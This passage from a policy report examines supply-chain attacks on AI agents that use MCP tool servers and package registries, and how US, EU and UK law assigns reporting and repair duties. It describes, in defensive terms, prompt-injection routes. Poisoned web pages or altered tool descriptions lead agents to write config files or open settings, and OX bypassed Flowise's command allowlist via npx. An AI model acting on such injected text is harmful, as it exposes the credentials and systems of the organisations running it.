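ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as saying that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the file. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival way of running agents, collects similar replies from LangChain, FastMCP and Cursor, and one from Google acknowledging a known issue with no fix planned soon. Anthropic changed its security policy to recommend caution but left developers responsible for securing their own code. Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a desktop program, but not for a hosted service like LangFlow, where a stranger supplies the command and the operator's machine runs it.

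Anthropic declined several changes OX had proposed to the kits, including a list of permitted commands and a setting that developers would have to switch on before running arbitrary ones. OX objected that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, would each have to discover and solve the problem. Flowise, another tool for building agents, had tried to solve it by permitting only certain commands and stripping out special characters. OX got past this in one step with an option of npx, a permitted command that runs npm packages. The same method would get past a similar list in Anthropic's kits unless the list left out npx, which many people use to start tool servers.

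That left the repair to each product's maker. Of the ten entries in OX Security's table, three are marked as patched, one as carrying a warning and six only as reported. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX's paper, reports that the company first notified LangFlow on 11 January and received the first direct acknowledgment on 18 March, 66 days later. Users of an unpatched product could sandbox it, take it off the public internet or turn the feature off.

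In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Hirschberg (2026) accepted OX's findings but rejected its framing. Hirschberg, who co-founded another security company, ARMO, pointed out that Git, npm, Jupyter and the code editor VS Code all read commands from files and run them, and that some of them ask for less permission than MCP programs do. In his view, such a file is a vulnerability only when an outsider's input can reach it. A 2024 flaw in Git was a real vulnerability because a malicious project could write to the folder from which Git runs scripts.

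Hirschberg does think agents make a difference, because all these designs rely on a person reading the file before the computer runs it, and an agent that has just read a poisoned web page can write the file itself. He would like programs to ask for approval again whenever the file changes, as the small tool direnv already does.

Hirschberg seems right about the kind of flaw this is, and OX seems right about who could most easily reduce it, since one change to the kits would reach every project built on them. Neither position gives a security agency a role. They disagree about which private company should bear the cost of a repair, and product-security law can settle that.

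### Hours for a registry, days for a state

Registries withdrew most of the malicious LiteLLM and Nx releases within a few hours, whereas CISA took eight days to publish its alert about the Shai-Hulud worm. The delay does not necessarily mean that CISA was negligent. A registry can withdraw a package worldwide at once, and only needs to know that the package is malicious. A government has to work out which agency has authority over which victims, and many of the victims and registries will be abroad. If its powers depend on who the attacker is, it must also identify them, and nobody has publicly identified the people who compromised Nx.

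Removing a package, however, doesn't stop attackers from using keys they have already stolen. After the Nx attack, an intruder wrecked one company's cloud systems days after npm had removed the malicious releases. Registries also respond best when an attack hits a popular package and people notice it. LangFlow's two months of silence show how slowly a maintainer can respond to a flaw that nobody is visibly exploiting. Speed is a good reason to let registries and maintainers handle the first day of an attack, but a weak reason to keep intelligence agencies out of the second week.

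### Why defenders want the details published

In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) described a flaw in the official MCP kit for Python that could let a malicious server redirect a login exchange and collect the credentials. The article also listed the fixed versions developers need, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. A private warning could not have replaced the article, because people download the MCP kits hundreds of millions of times a month and nobody has a list of those people.

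The agencies' own advice relies on open publication. The NSA tells organisations to follow public vulnerability records, suppliers' notices and the issue pages of open-source projects. Bots flooded FutureSearch's public warning about LiteLLM, which suggests that attackers also understand the value of such pages.

Attackers read these notices too. That matters little once a malicious package is in circulation, because the attacker already knows about it and most victims don't. When a flaw is still unpatched, the harm of informing attackers is closer to the benefit of warning users. When OX published, its table marked only three of ten entries as patched, so OX gave attackers a list of targets along with its advice to users.

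### Whom exceptional powers reach

Orders that exclude suppliers from government contracts would not affect TeamPCP, the group that Datadog blames for the LiteLLM compromise, because it does not bid for those contracts. A government could exclude LiteLLM or the scanner Trivy, but both were victims, and the attackers would still have had the stolen keys.

Volunteers are more likely than companies to be put off by the risk of a formal finding, because they have no lawyers and can simply quit. If reporting a stolen account could lead to a finding against her, Mira, the fictitious maintainer of tallydesk, would have a reason to delay the report or abandon the project, which would leave her 3,000 users with software that nobody maintains. This is a guess, since no government appears to have made such a finding against a volunteer.

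Excluding a supplier makes sense when the supplier is itself the danger. Sanctions and foreign intelligence collection target attackers, so the argument is strong against exclusion but hardly applies to the other exceptional powers.

### What calling something a security threat does

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde give a more general reason for caution in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with standing, usually an official, persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something people value. The audience then also accepts emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. They call this process securitization, and generally prefer to move issues back into ordinary politics.

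Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, applied the theory to computers. They argue that a threat to a network or to one person's machine has little political importance until somebody connects it to the state, society, the nation or the economy. One way to make the connection is to describe a cascading disaster. Another is to appeal to everyday experience, so that people see their own habits as part of the country's defence. A third is to present the matter as too technical for non-experts to debate.

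In the tallydesk example, the billing contractor's stolen passwords could lead to a city without water only if somebody wanted that and carried it out, and the thief may only have wanted cryptocurrency. *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, an essay published by the Mercatus Center, criticises the use of such scenarios to win support for cybersecurity policy, and it predates AI agents by years.

Securitization theory predicts that officials and vendors will link bad packages to the fate of the country, and that exceptional powers will follow. So far the language has appeared without the powers. The allied agencies open their guidance with the need to protect national security and critical infrastructure, then recommend logs and approved lists. OX called its findings "the mother of all AI supply chains" and asked for a software change. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, would reply that securitization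 also works through routine, so an intelligence agency's checklist can be part of it. But if both exceptional powers and their absence count as confirmation, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

The theory also can't show whether a threat is real. A true warning and an exaggerated one have the same form, and an official who called a foreign attack on a city's water a grave danger would be securitizing it and might well be right. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, return to Hansen and Nissenbaum's subject and treat it as ranging from cybercrime against individuals to national and economic security. An official can't use the theory to decide where on that range a given theft belongs. The theory is a good reason to ask for evidence before granting powers, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

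### If the remedies are known, why does it keep happening?

The strongest objection to ordinary governance is that good practice was already available and has not stopped the compromises. In May the NSA advised companies to choose tool servers with active maintainers. Six months later, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reported that coding agents were installing abandoned servers that appeared in their training data. A developer can follow the NSA's advice, but it doesn't help if the agent chooses the server.

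Another standard remedy is pinning, which fixes the exact version of a package so that it can't update itself. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned tool servers still silently fetched new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight. Pinning works only if it also covers all of the server's dependencies, as it did in LiteLLM's official container image.

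Marketplaces have done no better. OX looked at 15,465 listed tool servers and found no vetting, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some listings pointed to expired web domains, which a stranger could register and use to answer agents' requests. In November, Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that an attacker had published a fake extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor and tried to open a hidden connection from victims' machines. In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described tool servers that posed as cryptocurrency tools. They launched their malware before the agent made its first tool call, so asking the user to approve each call would have come too late.

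Defenders of ordinary governance can reply that few people have applied the remedies. For its April report, OX submitted a harmless test entry to eleven directories. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that nine directories published the entry, one did not respond and GitHub rejected it. So review can work, but it protects only people who install from a directory that reviews its entries. The December attackers also used GitHub, which lets anyone publish code outside its reviewed directory.

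A better reply is that the national-security label would not have stopped these attacks either. Someone would still have had to review the listings, fix the dependencies and keep agents away from abandoned servers, and an intelligence agency has no particular advantage in that work. Ordinary governance also doesn't have to be voluntary, since legislators can impose reporting and repair duties on companies without treating anyone as an enemy of the state. This answers the objection, but only by accepting that voluntary good practice is not enough. Marketplaces that publish tools unchecked have had more than a year of warnings, and most of them probably won't change until the law requires it.

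## Who must secure, report and repair under cybersecurity law

Existing cybersecurity law places most duties on the organisations that run a compromised package and few on those who publish or host it. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a volunteer who publishes a free tool server has almost no duties, and the registry that hosts it has few. A hospital whose agent installs a compromised server may have to notify several authorities, and in the EU may have to do so within a day of noticing the incident.

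Much of this law is new or has yet to take effect. The EU's reporting duties for software makers began on 11 September 2026. As of 10 November, the main US reporting rule was awaiting White House approval, and as of 24 November, the main British bill was going through Parliament.

### The volunteer and the free tool server

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closest to regulating somebody like Mira. It treats software as a product whose maker must design it securely and keep repairing it. According to the European Commission's summary, reproduced in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026), the duties run from planning and design through to maintenance, and some products that matter especially for security may need an outside assessment before sale. Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027, including free security updates, usually for at least five years.

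The act applies only to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Mira gives tallydesk away and earns nothing from it, so she is not a manufacturer under the act. Donations that only cover her costs would not change that. Selling technical support at a profit could, and so could requiring users to provide personal data that she doesn't need for security or compatibility.

The law places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software that businesses use. A foundation that pays for the upkeep of a popular library is the typical case, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, may be another. A steward must write a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in software it helps to develop, and serious incidents on the systems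 it provides to developers. The authorities cannot fine it. The article that creates these duties takes effect only in December 2027, so stewards seem to have over a year longer than manufacturers before they must report anything. Mira cannot be a steward, because only legal persons such as companies and foundations qualify.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general law of this kind for software. A 2022 British act sets security requirements for connected consumer devices, which do not include downloaded tool servers. The British government's 2025 code of practice for software suppliers is voluntary.

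Exempting Mira is sensible, since she might stop maintaining tallydesk if she had to meet a manufacturer's duties without a manufacturer's income. The Cyber Resilience Act instead places duties on companies that build her work into products they sell. From December 2027, they must check the components they use, including free ones, and tell the maintainer about any vulnerability they find. That works well when there is such a company between Mira and the user, but an agent can install tallydesk straight from the registry without one.

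### The registry

npm and PyPI look like infrastructure in the everyday sense, since machines all over the world fetch code from them. In US law, though, what makes infrastructure critical is how much harm its loss would do. A registry that went down for a day would hold up a great many programmers, but software that people had already installed would keep running. The LiteLLM and Nx compromises did their damage while the registries were working normally. A test built around outages measures the wrong thing here.

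The proposed rule under CIRCIA, the US law on reporting incidents at critical infrastructure, would determine who must report mostly by size and sector. According to Poireault (2026), in *US*, it would apply to any organisation in one of 16 critical sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and to certain categories of any size, such as hospitals and communications providers. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would presumably cover GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that owns the npm registry, but probably not the small non-profit foundation that owns PyPI. Even a covered registry would only have to report incidents that it suffered itself, and publishing a package from a stolen account is arguably not a break-in at the registry.

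EU law mostly leaves out package registries. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting software in a package manager does not count as putting it on the market. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of essential services, covers cloud providers, online marketplaces and internet domain name registries, but does not name package registries. A package registry could still be covered because of another part of its owner's business.

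UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an August proposal from Lord Birt to regulate anyone who creates software for distribution, distributes it for other businesses or manages services for distributing it. That wording would cover a registry and might cover tool-server makers, although the bill's size threshold would exempt the smallest makers. Birt saw a need for the amendment, which suggests that the bill did not clearly cover either group.

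So none of these laws required PyPI to quarantine LiteLLM in March, but it did within hours.

### Companies that sell tool servers, agents and models

A company that publishes a free tool server to attract customers to its paid service is in a different position from Mira. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, software given away for free can still count as commercial if the supplier uses it to earn money from something else. Postmark's official server would probably count, because it sends email through a service that Postmark charges for. It is less clear whether the impostor's copy on npm would count, but its publisher used it to steal email and would be unlikely to comply with a reporting duty.

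Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting the product's security. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the change as more thorough reporting on a tighter timeline. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due two weeks after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident. The reports go to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. The reporting duty covers products that were already on sale when it took effect.

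The definition of a severe incident fits supply-chain compromises well. It includes an event that could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems, which is what a poisoned release is designed to do. It also includes an event that could weaken the product's ability to protect important data or functions. If a vendor's tool description has been altered to instruct a model to open the settings file, the vendor has probably suffered the second kind of event, even though the code is unchanged.

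The reporting duty does less to speed up repairs. A researcher's private report of a flaw does not trigger the duty unless the manufacturer also has reliable evidence of malicious exploitation, so the duty alone would not have shortened LangFlow's 66-day silence towards OX Security. From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish a policy for receiving reports of them.

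The act fits agents badly in two ways. First, a tool server that runs on the vendor's own machine is a service, and the act covers remote services mainly when a product depends on them to work. A standalone remote server may instead fall under NIS2, if its operator is large enough and the server counts as a cloud service. Second, the act requires manufacturers to check the components they integrate, which they can do only if they know what those components are. When a company's agent selects tallydesk by itself on a customer's computer, it is unclear whether the company has integrated anything. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the Commission was consulting on draft guidance to the act in March. If the final guidance does not address tools that agents select themselves, manufacturers will have good reason to read the duty to check components narrowly.

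An AI developer that sells software has the same duties as other manufacturers. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the model itself and report serious incidents. A customer's poisoned tool server would probably count as a serious incident only if it led to harm such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

British law on AI developers was still changing late in the year. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's "relevant digital services" included large language models and chatbots. In October, the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain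 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Smith's worry about breadth is fair, but an investigator trying to learn why a model acted on a sentence in a tool description would need to run the model, and only its developer can provide full access.

### The company that deploys the agent

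Most companies that use agents don't run hospitals or power stations, so their legal duties after a compromise depend mainly on whose data they lost. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to notify the data-protection authority of a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. British law sets the same deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline to 96 hours. Each US state has its own law on notifying people whose data has been stolen.

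Companies with shares on a US exchange must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days, under a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). "Material" roughly means that a reasonable investor would think it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when the theft happens, and the company must decide without unreasonable delay. The rule covers systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so an intrusion at a supplier can require disclosure. Few companies would have to disclose the theft of a key that they revoked the next morning.

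The SEC rule has a narrow national-security exception. The attorney general can delay a disclosure, at first for up to 30 days, by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The exception changes only the date of publication, which shows that officials don't have to choose one framing for a whole incident.

The most detailed American guide to prevention is SP 800-161, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2022. It advises organisations to identify the suppliers they depend on most, write security requirements into contracts, ask for bills of materials and keep monitoring suppliers after the purchase. It is mainly for federal agencies, but private companies can adopt it voluntarily or be required by contract to follow parts of it.

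The guide relies mainly on contracts, so it can't bind Mira, who hasn't signed one with anyone. For free software, NIST also recommends measures that a user can take alone, such as keeping an internal store of components that staff have checked. That would have stopped an agent from installing tallydesk 2.4.1, but only if the company had also blocked the agent from reaching the public registry.

### Hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure

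#### United States

Each of the 16 American sectors has a lead agency, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA coordinates among them but has little power over private companies. According to Mascellino, only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. It invites everyone else to report voluntarily. CISA has also been understaffed. In September, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was about to fill those posts while finishing the CIRCIA rule and setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry.

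CIRCIA would give CISA a much larger role. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault he estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, including 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors. CISA could subpoena organisations that did not report, and the government could take them to court. Those that did report would have to keep the relevant logs and messages for two years. Their reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators could not use them as evidence in enforcement, but the incidents themselves could still be investigated.

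The 2022 act sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, but the rest depends on an overdue rule. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then targets of May and September 2026, and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. Nobody outside government has seen the final text, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Its definitions of a covered organisation and a reportable incident could differ from those in the April 2024 proposal.

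In that proposal, an incident is "substantial", and so reportable, if it has any one of four effects:

1. A substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's systems.
2. A serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations.
3. Disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services.
4. Unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a supply-chain compromise, or through a compromised cloud, managed-service or data-hosting provider.

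The fourth has no minimum level of harm. A utility that found a poisoned package had read one private file would apparently have to report it, but might not have to report a thief who guessed a password and read the same file. The difference makes sense because CISA presumably wants to hear early about attacks that could have many other victims. It could also produce a flood of reports after an attack like the Shai-Hulud worm.

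Downloading a poisoned package would not by itself trigger the duty to report, because access must also have occurred. The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes that a reportable incident has happened. Poor logging can therefore postpone the deadline, since an organisation that keeps no record of which tools its agents install may not form that belief for weeks.

Overlapping reporting requirements are a common complaint. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements.

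#### European Union

NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including health, energy, water and digital infrastructure. It requires them to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's vulnerabilities and software development practices. Mira may or may not be a "direct supplier" to an organisation that has never contacted her, and the people who wrote the packages tallydesk depends on almost certainly are not.

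NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later, deadlines similar to those of the Cyber Resilience Act. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The words "could cause" matter when keys are stolen, because the worst misuse may come after the reporting deadline. Each member state must set the maximum fine for the most important organisations to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 is a directive, so it binds organisations through national laws, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

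#### United Kingdom

Britain still relies on 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to report an incident within 72 hours if it significantly affects the continuity of the service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules to data centres and managed service providers, which are companies that run other organisations' computer systems. It would also require an initial notification within 24 hours. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that the government had broadened the test for reportable incidents again. Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, wanted reports also to state whether an incident involved a kind of AI failure new to the sector (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). That would help officials notice an attack that worked through a tool description.

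The bill also lets regulators designate a company of any size as a "critical supplier" if it directly supplies an essential, digital or managed service and an incident at the company could disrupt that service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026) records MPs discussing the "compound risk" that arises when attackers reach one managed service provider with many customers in a regulated sector.

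A poisoned tool server creates the same risk, but designation suits a stable supplier that the regulator already knows. No regulator is likely to have heard of tallydesk before the attack, and a hospital's agent might use it for only two days. Written evidence to the committee, published by UK Parliament, objected that suppliers would be designated without corresponding baseline duties. If that is right, suppliers would be designated before anyone had settled what they must do.

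The Commons considered amendments from the Lords on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That version of the bill would also extend technology providers' duties to notify customers about significant incidents. Enforcement is not expected until 2028, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

### A hospital installs tallydesk

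Suppose a hospital with 300 beds uses an agent to process bills. At 2 am on Monday, the agent needs an invoice tool and installs tallydesk 2.4.1 from the registry. Malware in the release sends the hospital's credentials to the attacker, who uses them to copy the bills of 4,000 patients. At 9 am on Tuesday, the registry removes the release. At 2 pm on Wednesday, the hospital's security team finds the version number in a log and discovers that the bills were copied. The wards stay open throughout.

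In the United States, the hospital has no duty to tell CISA while the CIRCIA rule is not in force. Its main duty comes from HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which requires it to tell the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Because the breach affects more than 500 people, the hospital must also notify the health department within the same period, as well as the local media if more than 500 of the patients live in one state. If the hospital belongs to a listed company, that company must also decide whether the theft is material.

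The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, and this theft came through a supply-chain compromise, so the hospital would have until 2 pm on Saturday to report it to CISA. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) advises health organisations to plan for the CIRCIA deadline alongside HIPAA's.

An EU hospital that decided the incident was significant would have to send a first warning by 2 pm on Thursday and a fuller notification by 2 pm on Saturday. It would also have to notify the data-protection authority separately by the same time on Saturday. It would probably have to tell the patients too, because medical bills can reveal a diagnosis.

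A British hospital would have to notify the data-protection regulator by Saturday afternoon. It would probably not have to report the incident under the 2018 regulations, because patients received their treatment as usual. The bill would cover more incidents of this sort, and the first notification would be due on Thursday.

The other parties have far fewer duties. Neither Mira nor the registry has to report anything in any of the three places, although the registry knew about the malicious release 29 hours before the hospital did. The company that sold the hospital its agent has to report in the EU only if the theft counts as an incident affecting the security of its own product, and it could argue that the theft doesn't count because the product did what the hospital had permitted. If the developer of the underlying model handled patient data under a contract with the hospital, it would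 have to report breaches of the data in its care in the US, but nobody took anything from its systems.

The table gives each party's main duties as of early December 2026.

| Party | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainer | No specific duty | None while the work is non-commercial | No specific duty |
| Package registry | None yet; under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a large one would report its own incidents | None for hosting alone | No specific duty |
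| Tool-server vendor | Contract terms; CIRCIA if covered | Reports after 24 and 72 hours; secure design and repair from December 2027 | Voluntary code; possible designation as a critical supplier under the bill |
| AI developer | Contract terms; CIRCIA if covered | As for vendors; AI Act duties for the most capable models | New powers in preparation |
| Company deploying the agent | State breach laws; SEC disclosure in four business days if listed and the incident is material | Data-breach report within 72 hours | Data-breach report within 72 hours |
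| Critical-infrastructure operator, such as a hospital | HIPAA notices within 60 days; under CIRCIA, 72 hours for incidents and 24 for ransoms once the rule is in force | NIS2 reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and a month, plus the data-breach report | 72 hours if the service suffers; 24 and 72 hours under the bill; data-breach report within 72 hours |

The hospital was the last of these parties to find out, and it is the only one with a definite deadline. This is partly deliberate, because the hospital knows what it lost and owes a duty to its patients, and no registry could tell the authorities whose bills are missing. But the registry may be able to identify which addresses downloaded version 2.4.1, and it has no duty to tell anyone.

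### Repairs and who pays for them

The hospital must secure its own network again, because each of these regimes requires it to protect its systems or its patients' data. No one has a legal duty to repair tallydesk, though Mira will probably do it if she can get her account back.

Recovering the cost is harder. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from its maker if a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal files. The directive excludes free software that isn't supplied commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. A patient whose treatment went wrong after an attack might have a claim against the agent's seller, if a court agreed that the agent was defective. The hospital could not recover its own losses this way,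 because only individuals can claim under the directive. It would have to rely on its contract with the seller, and software contracts usually limit such claims.

Martin, in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, reported that the British government would consult on widening its security rules for software and connected devices, and on whether to change who is liable for incidents. The plan's only new legal obligation was a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and some infrastructure operators.

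### Warning the other users

The hospital would report to authorities and patients, but the other companies that use tallydesk need to know that version 2.4.1 is malicious and where it sends the credentials. CISA says it uses incident reports to identify campaigns and warn likely targets. But with a 72-hour deadline, the report might arrive three days after the hospital understood what had happened, and CISA would still have to write its warning.

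Companies can share such details with each other much sooner. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages voluntary sharing by protecting companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack according to its rules. Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since extended it for short periods.

The act's latest extension was due to expire in December 2026. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it for another ten years. If the act lapsed, the hospital could still send its evidence to other hospitals, but its lawyers would have more reason to review the message first. In the tallydesk case, a day's delay would give the attacker another day to use every key that tallydesk's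 other users had not yet revoked.

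## The case for treating compromises as a national-security matter

Reporting laws require victims to tell a regulator about a compromise, but they do little about a foreign intelligence service that holds the victim's keys and can wait to use them. People who want a national-security response make four arguments: hostile states already attack through the software supply chain; one compromised component can affect government, defence and infrastructure systems at the same time; attackers can use stolen agent credentials later for espionage or sabotage; and only states can deter a state attacker.

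Hardly anyone has made all four arguments about AI agents specifically. The main American advocates were answering related questions, such as how to defend against AI-assisted hacking or whether companies should use Chinese models.

### Three triggers

These advocates call something a national-security threat for three different reasons: the attacker works for a state, the target is vital to the state, or the supplier is under a foreign state's influence. Any one of these can be true without the others. Only the first applies when North Korean thieves poison a package to steal cryptocurrency from a games company, and only the second when a teenager locks up the computers of a city's water utility. If an American holiday-rental site runs a Chinese model that has never behaved harmfully, the supplier is the only possible concern.

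The remedies also differ. Sanctions and counter-intelligence are aimed at attackers, while a water utility needs protection no matter who is attacking it, and distrust of a supplier leads to rules about what to buy.

Some analysts distinguish between these triggers, though members of Congress tend not to. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a report on Chinese AI that separates the Chinese state's direct use of AI systems from the dependence that grows as cheap Chinese models spread.

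### States already use this route

States already use supply-chain compromises. Google attributed the axios compromise to a group it links to North Korea, and in 2020 Russian intelligence reached US government departments through an update to SolarWinds' network software. An intelligence service that has succeeded this way has no obvious reason to leave AI agents alone, since agents often have broader permissions than the programs around them.

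Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, testified on 4 June 2026 to a House subcommittee examining how AI was changing cybersecurity and the resilience of infrastructure. In her written evidence, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), she said that the most advanced models remain hard to compromise directly, so attackers target the open-source wrapper libraries, connectors and configuration tools around them. She thought that protecting this software required a structural change in governance and that patching after the event would not be enough.

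Her example, however, was TeamPCP, a criminal group. In her examples involving states, the attackers used AI but did not poison the tools that other people's agents depend on. A suspected Chinese group had used agents to map and probe Asian technology companies, and a North Korean group, APT45, had sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse ways of exploiting known flaws.

Much of the evidence on this side also gives good reason to worry about the attackers but little information about supply-chain compromise as their route. In December 2025, after Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign run largely by AI, Senators Hassan and Ernst asked the National Cyber Director for a "robust response" to foreign adversaries that deploy autonomous AI. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on Chinese and North Korean hackers who use AI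 to analyse stolen information and spread through networks.

A hacking tool's country of origin also causes confusion, because it doesn't identify the tool's user if anyone can download it. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) describes an FBI warning about a Chinese tool that automates much of an intrusion and had been used in dozens of attacks in Japan, South Korea and the United States.

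So the first argument depends partly on inference, but the inference is reasonable. Joyce reasoned similarly about newly discovered flaws. Google had confirmed only one case of attackers using AI to build an exploit for such a flaw, and those attackers were criminals, but she inferred that states were doing significant research of their own. Criminals have shown that poisoning an agent's dependencies works and takes few resources, and a competent spy would do it more quietly. This reasoning supports keeping security agencies informed when the attacker may be a state, but it doesn't show how often that is the case.

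### One component, many victims

On 17 November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they argued that AI finds software weaknesses, and helps attackers exploit them, faster than many organisations can respond. They did not think individual companies could solve a problem that spans the whole digital economy.

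Their first example of the damage a shared component can do is PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites. In October, AI uncovered serious flaws in it, some of them decades old, and governments and companies took their sites offline to install the fixes. These flaws were vulnerabilities, not a compromise, but a poisoned PHP release would have reached the same organisations. Repairs can also disrupt many organisations at once. Clayton told Fox Business that hurried patching had caused a run of outages at banks, technology companies and airlines, because systems did not always come back as expected.

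An attacker would have to break in forty times to compromise forty utilities that use separate tools, but if all those tools depend on one library, a single stolen password may be enough. Each utility will pay to protect itself, but none has much reason to pay for the security of a library that the other thirty-nine also use. Somebody has to act for all of them, and a government is the obvious candidate.

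Which part of the government is another matter. What the senators asked for was mostly ordinary cybersecurity:

- NIST would write guidance and tests for defensive AI tools, and CISA would speed up their adoption by banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses.
- NIST would also lead on standards for the agents that search for flaws, including limits on their permissions, continuous monitoring, and the security of the models and software supply chains they depend on.
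- A national "grand challenge" would test whether AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and effective protection, in federal systems, infrastructure and defence supply chains.

Cantwell and Rounds requested no sanctions, supplier bans or secrecy, though they did want the resulting plan to specify any legal authorities it needed. Their letter is good evidence that two senior legislators consider agents' supply chains a national problem, but much weaker evidence that they want intelligence officers to run the response. They may have addressed it to Clayton because he chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, a role described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

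The shared-dependence argument is based on who relies on the compromised software, so it applies even if the attacker is an amateur. Its weakness is that almost any popular package is on a government computer somewhere. A compromised invoice tool is a nuisance to a ministry if it is on a clerk's laptop but could be an emergency inside a system that controls water pressure, and download counts don't show where a package is installed.

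### Keys that keep their value

A power company's control network holds little worth selling, so an intruder who stays there for months most likely wants to be able to cut the power one day. American officials have reached this conclusion about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), Joyce told the subcommittee that such groups were in US infrastructure for possible "kinetic action", meaning physical attack, at a time of their choosing. In August 2025, CISA and its partners also warned of a deliberate and sustained Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to infrastructure networks around the world.

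Credentials stolen from agents would suit this purpose well because they often grant broad, long-lived access. An agent also works at odd hours and accesses many files, so an intruder using its key may not look unusual. Joyce warned in her written evidence that the AI service keys exposed by TeamPCP's attacks could give someone further access for a conventional intrusion.

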